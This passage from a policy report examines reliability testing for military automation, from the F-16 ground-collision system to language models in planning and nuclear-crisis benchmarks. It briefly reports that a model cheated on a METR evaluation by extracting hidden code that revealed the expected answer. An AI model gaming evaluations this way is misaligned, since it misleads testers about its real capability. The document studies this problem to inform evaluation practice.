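Flight testers planned to simulate every run first, begin with at least four seconds to spare, and then reduce the margin on selected runs to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the trials were independent and realistic, that would show at least 99.8% reliability at 95% confidence, but not how often the system might act when it should not.

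The developers also had to decide whether pilots could override a recovery. According to material from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team first allowed this at all times because pilots insisted on final authority. The team reconsidered after tests showed that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its height limit. Lockheed Martin says the fielded system does have an override. This case complicates the principle that a person should always have the last word, because the pilot who most needs rescue may also be the most likely to steer the wrong way.

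### Lives saved, and what the count leaves out

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Lockheed Martin now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an older count. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

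In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. It has already saved more than ten lives. The counts are strong evidence that the system saves lives, but they come from organisations that developed it. They also leave out unnecessary recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

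According to Shapiro, the system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but officials halted the programme because of a misleading analysis of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not show accident rates. According to Skoog's slides, from around 2009, the system could have prevented seven crashes and five deaths since the later project began.

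### How pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also trusted it more because they had seen it work and because it pulled up much as they would have. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so that it does not surprise the pilot.

Ordinary pilots had resisted the idea for years. Skoog, NASA's project manager, described "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of fielding, as quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. Skoog supported the project and so is not a neutral judge, but interviews with operational F-16 pilots point the same way. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in its first year that pilots generally trusted the system but remained sceptical.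 Reports of lives saved strengthened their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware.

Both studies raised the possibility that the arrowheads change how pilots fly. A pilot who can see exactly how close a recovery is might fly lower or more aggressively in combat, using up the safety margin. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but the Air Force could find out by comparing how close pilots flew to the ground before and after it installed the system.

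### What carries over to machine learning

Auto GCAS's record doesn't show that a monitor could catch a target classifier's mistakes with similar reliability. Auto GCAS relies on conventional software, the physics of flight, and a map of terrain that doesn't move and that an enemy can't disguise. A classifier has no comparable map of which vehicles are hostile, and the enemy is trying to mislead it.

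Its design methods carry over better. Developers can rank their priorities, ask operators which interventions they would accept, and measure the time left to act. They can also put a conventional safeguard around a learned controller. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Air Force and DARPA were flying AI-capable F-16s with a person supervising. A ground-collision system could in principle protect such an aircraft whether a person or an AI was flying it, and engineers would not have to redesign the system each time they retrained the AI. But it would not stop the aircraft from attacking the wrong target, such as a civilian bus, while flying at a safe height.

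Testers would also have to check how the AI behaves with the safeguard in place. Human pilots rarely trigger it, but a controller trained with it switched on might learn to fly at the limit and rely on the safeguard to correct it. Even a very reliable safeguard would eventually fail if the AI triggered it hundreds of times a day.

### How long people need to take over

A person is an adequate fallback only if

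time to detect + time to warn + time to take over < time until harm.

The unconscious student in the F-16 could not have met this condition, however good the warning. Conscious people vary widely in how quickly they take over. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from about two seconds to nearly 26, and they generally took longer when they had been busy with another task.

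Drivers may respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well. A drone operator also has to work out where the camera is pointing and what it has already passed over. Other work can interfere too. Larwood and colleagues cite a 2023 incident in which an air traffic controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. A standard should base its time limit on the slower operators in a realistic trial. If they cannot take over in time, the machine needs an automatic fallback.

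Rarely used skills can also fade, some faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand and scan their instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Drone operators may similarly remember how to move the camera but become worse at judging where to look.

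Regular practice without the aid should help, but operators will miss more vehicles during flights when it is off. If they miss 4% of vehicles with the aid and 20% without it, switching it off on one flight in ten raises the average to 5.6%. Practising on recorded video avoids those extra misses and lets instructors check the operators' answers.

### Repairing trust after a failure

A well-timed message can restore some trust after a machine makes a mistake. In a 2015 experiment by Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, 319 people took part in a simulated evacuation with a robot that had earlier made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not if it came immediately after the mistake.

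Verbal attempts to repair trust seem to work less well after repeated failures. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert reported in 2023 that apologies, explanations and promises never fully restored people's view of a robot that kept making mistakes, and that denials worked worst. Performing well again can help, as it did with the US Army's squad robot, but only slowly.

An apology does harm if it persuades operators to follow an aid that is still faulty. An explanation is more useful when it helps them predict the next failure. For example, "the aid missed 12 of 30 vehicles in dust" would help an operator decide when to search the raw video, while "the aid has been improved" would not.

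Operators also have to judge how far one failure should affect their trust in other machines. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that an unreliable drone increased pilots' workload but did not lower their trust in the other drones. Lyons, who worked on the study, cautioned that other researchers need to repeat it. Keeping the same trust in the other drones makes sense if one drone has a broken sensor, but not if they all run the same faulty software. After a failure, a force should tell operators which systems share the fault, and retest the repaired version before encouraging operators to rely on it.

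### A resilience requirement for the drone aid

The table gives a possible requirement for the drone aid. Its figures are illustrative, and a force would need to adjust them after trials with its own operators.

| Event | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The software freezes or the video feed fails | Remove the boxes, sound a tone and display the cause within two seconds |
| Dust takes the aid outside its envelope | Give the same warning within two seconds in at least 80% of cases, with false warnings in no more than 6% of clear periods |
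| The operator takes over | Begin searching the raw video within 15 seconds of the warning, during a normal shift |
| The team works without the aid | Miss no more than 20% of vehicles in clear air and 30% in dust |
| The fault ends | Restart within 60 seconds, but show boxes again only after 30 seconds of good conditions |
| The drone loses contact | Mark the last picture as old within five seconds; continue recording on the planned route for up to ten minutes, then fly to a preset recovery point |
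| Contact returns | Label every earlier box with its time; allow no strike based on one without a fresh look |
| The unit reports a serious failure | Keep the aid switched off in those conditions until an independent tester has replayed the failure and tried new cases |

Testers could require the system to meet each time limit in at least 95% of cases, except for dust, which has its own rate. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row. For software faults, testers can run most of these trials automatically. The takeover limit is more expensive to test because it needs 59 operators, each facing one unexpected failure. Operators can't be reused because a second failure would surprise them less. A small force could require 90% instead and test 29 operators, but it would have to accept that up to one in ten might take longer than 15 seconds.

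## Can general-purpose AI models be held to such a standard?

Armed forces can hold a general-purpose AI model to a reliability standard for one use at a time, but not for everything users might ask of it. A language model may also answer the same question differently between runs, and developers replace models every few months. Test results for these models therefore cover less and go out of date sooner than those for the drone aid.

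### Why a language model has no single reliability

Reliability is measured for a specified function, and a language model has many. A staff officer might ask the same model to translate an intercepted message, summarise a week of the drone aid's reports and suggest where to send a patrol. A mistranslation, an omitted sighting and a bad suggestion are different failures with different consequences, and a good score on one task is weak evidence of reliability on the others.

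*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The evidence may no longer apply once anyone changes the model, its instructions, its connected tools or the documents it searches. A unit could therefore invalidate its own test results by adding a folder of new reports, even if the developer had changed nothing.

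Pan and colleagues also consider a model's behaviour reliable when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. Testers should score such responses separately, because counting "cannot tell" as an error rewards guessing.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Two models that are each right 60% of the time can behave very differently. Suppose one always answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly, while the other has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first model, but the second model's errors have no such pattern. It would answer a given question correctly five times in a row only about 8% of the time.

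Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked through 165 general office and research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of it, and asked the model how confident it was in its result. They scored consistency on each task as

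consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A single failure in five runs lowers it to 0.36.

Every model was only modestly consistent, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the developer allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Sensitivity to wording varied widely, and models generally handled broken tools better than rephrased instructions. Over two years of new releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. None of the tasks was military, and the same models might perform differently in other software.

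Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, had improved noticeably. But a model whose stated confidence is 80% for every answer, and which is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated yet doesn't help an operator choose which answers to check. To be useful for that, its confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Newer models had generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones.

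Another measure is the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines as the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-4's horizon on software tasks was about four minutes. A 50% success rate is too low for most military work, so the shorter horizon at 80% success is more relevant, although a model would still fail one in five tasks of that length. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a second-hand figure of about three hours at 80% for Claude Mythos in May 2026, when METR's chart ended.

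Time horizons have become harder to estimate as models master the test tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". For military testers, cheating is a worse problem than statistical noise, because if a model can find the answer key to a target-identification test, its score doesn't show how well it would identify targets without the key.

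Strong test scores may not carry over to ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### What models leave out of military plans

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of current models in military planning. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The test uses ten fictional crises written by planning experts, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them unconfirmed or contradictory. Twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements.

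The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. On average, the main group of 16 models met 58% of requirements whose answer appeared in a single document, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgement no document contained. Briefs typically contained three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance as harmful, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving models more time to reason changed their scores little and in no consistent direction.

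Six in ten of the missed requirements were outright omissions. These are hard for an operator to catch, just as a truck that a detection system fails to mark is harder to notice than a boulder it marks by mistake. A planner can check each statement in a brief and still not realise that a key risk is missing.

The 62% cannot be compared with human performance, because the researchers did not ask planners to write briefs of their own. Four planners who graded a sample agreed with one another only moderately. A human team needs a week or more to write such a brief, so an incomplete draft may still be useful to planners who go on to read the documents, though it is much less useful to those who read the draft instead.

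### How advice in a crisis changes between runs

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. On 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. Anyone who ran such a prompt once would have no sign that the next run might contradict the first.

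A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, giving five matching answers on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Across all models, 31% of answers were nuclear threats or strikes when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The scenarios have no correct answers, and the researchers did not measure how often human experts would disagree.

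Small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country that could destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When the country it was advising was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40% of English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised that to 93%, although the instruction contained no information about the crisis. The prompts presented the crisis as a game in which launching guaranteed victory, so these rates do not predict advice in a real crisis, but they suggest that allies who consult one model in different languages should test it in each.

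Time pressure can matter as much. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model tested only without deadlines could behave very differently in a crisis with one, so the operating envelope should include time pressure.

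It is unclear whether newer models are steadier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models escalated simulated conflicts, and a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when their instructions encouraged coercion. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least and Kimi K2.6 most. The studies used different games, so they cannot establish a trend. There is better evidence of progress in planning, where GPT-6 Astra scored clearly higher than GPT-5.4.

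How a force sets up a model can matter as much as which model it buys. In the war game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), reducing the randomness of a model's output and prompting it to reflect on de-escalation each cut violent escalation by over 80%. Testers should therefore evaluate the complete system that staff will use, including its instructions and settings.

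### Maven and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps military staff find and rank targets. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US missile struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. An investigation began in March (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post), and members of Congress called for its results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon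 had still not released them by 26 November (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek, 2026).

Accounts of the cause come from the press. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of interviews with officials involved in the unreleased review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI for the strike, which killed at least 123 children. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, which was one of several causes the officials named.

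Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Anthropic cannot find out how its model contributed to a failure, it cannot correct the model or warn other users.

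The public record does not show whether Claude, another part of Maven or a person first proposed the target, or whether the software made a mistake or accurately processed old information. A reliable model can still produce a wrong target from an outdated record. If 2% of the records in a target database were out of date and a model handled 99% of records correctly, about 30 of 1,000 targets would be wrong, and 20 would still be wrong with a perfect model.

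Ordinary tests could miss all 20. If testers used the same database as their answer key, they would mark the model's answers correct, and repeated runs would agree. Pan and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. A standard for a targeting system therefore has to limit how old the system's data can be and require fresh evidence of what is at each location.

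Fresh evidence takes time to check. At half an hour per target, a cell of 20 people could not verify 1,000 targets in a day. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Two days before the war began, Anthropic publicly refused to lift its bans on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei argued that leading AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. Amodei objected to current performance and safeguards, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital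 to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But it insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the department increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

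The Pentagon's reply addressed who should decide, but not the argument about reliability. Its case on who should decide is reasonable, because a government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters, and commanders need to know that a tool will not be withdrawn during a war. But a lawful use can still be unreliable. US law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's own directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in them without giving a figure.

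Research on these models supports Anthropic's narrower claim. A model whose answer can change when a prompt is rerun or reworded is poorly suited to controlling a weapon that nobody can stop. However, Anthropic did not state what level of reliability would be enough, so the Pentagon had no test it could try to pass. The limit on autonomous weapons also would not have covered Maven, because a person makes the final decision there, by Amodei's account. Even then, the harm can be just as serious if staff rely too heavily on a model's target list.

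### Approving each use separately

The most practical approach is to approve a model for particular uses. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, build the method in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* around a claim that a system will be effective and acceptably safe "while operating within its defined scope". For a language model, the scope could be one task, carried out by one version of the model with fixed instructions, a known set of documents and trained users. A force might approve a model to summarise the drone aid's reports for analysts who also have the originals, but not to suggest targets from them. The force would need to retest the model after an update.

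This lets the evidence match the possible harm. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. But each demanding use then needs its own test. Showing 99% reliability for 20 uses would take 5,980 flawless trials, and running one case five times does not count as five independent trials. A force could test a few dangerous uses this thoroughly and rely on brief checks for the rest.

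Enforcement is harder because a chat window accepts any request, and an officer in a hurry may ask a tool approved for summaries to rank targets. Written rules will not prevent this when three million people are due to get access. Each approved use needs its own interface, which rejects other requests and keeps a log. Somebody also has to run the approvals, but the Pentagon's main manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, and Kane and Chaudhry note that NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, does not identify an office responsible for assurance.

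Restricting outputs makes some failures easier to detect. If a model must choose from a fixed list, software can ask it the same question five times and withhold the answer if the responses differ. But a list can also force a bad answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. Any list should include a way to decline. A developer's own restrictions need testing too. In the planning test, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs, mostly mid-sentence and without a message explaining why.

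A traceable-source requirement links each statement to a dated document that the user can open. This helps with invented facts and, if someone checks the dates, with outdated ones. It does little about omissions. In one planning brief, Claude Opus 5 cited a table of seven partner governments three times but named none of them, writing only "willing regional partners".

| Failure | Restricting outputs | Requiring traceable sources |
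|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Prevents it only where every permitted answer is real | Exposes it if someone opens the source |
| Outdated fact | No help | Exposes it if someone checks the date |
| Omission | A form can show that a section is empty, but not that an item is missing | Little help |
| Answers that change between runs | Makes disagreement easy to count | Little help |

Omissions need a separate check. For a sample of cases, a planner could read the documents and list the main points before seeing the model's draft. Comparing the list with the draft would show how much the model leaves out and keep the planner in practice at finding omissions.
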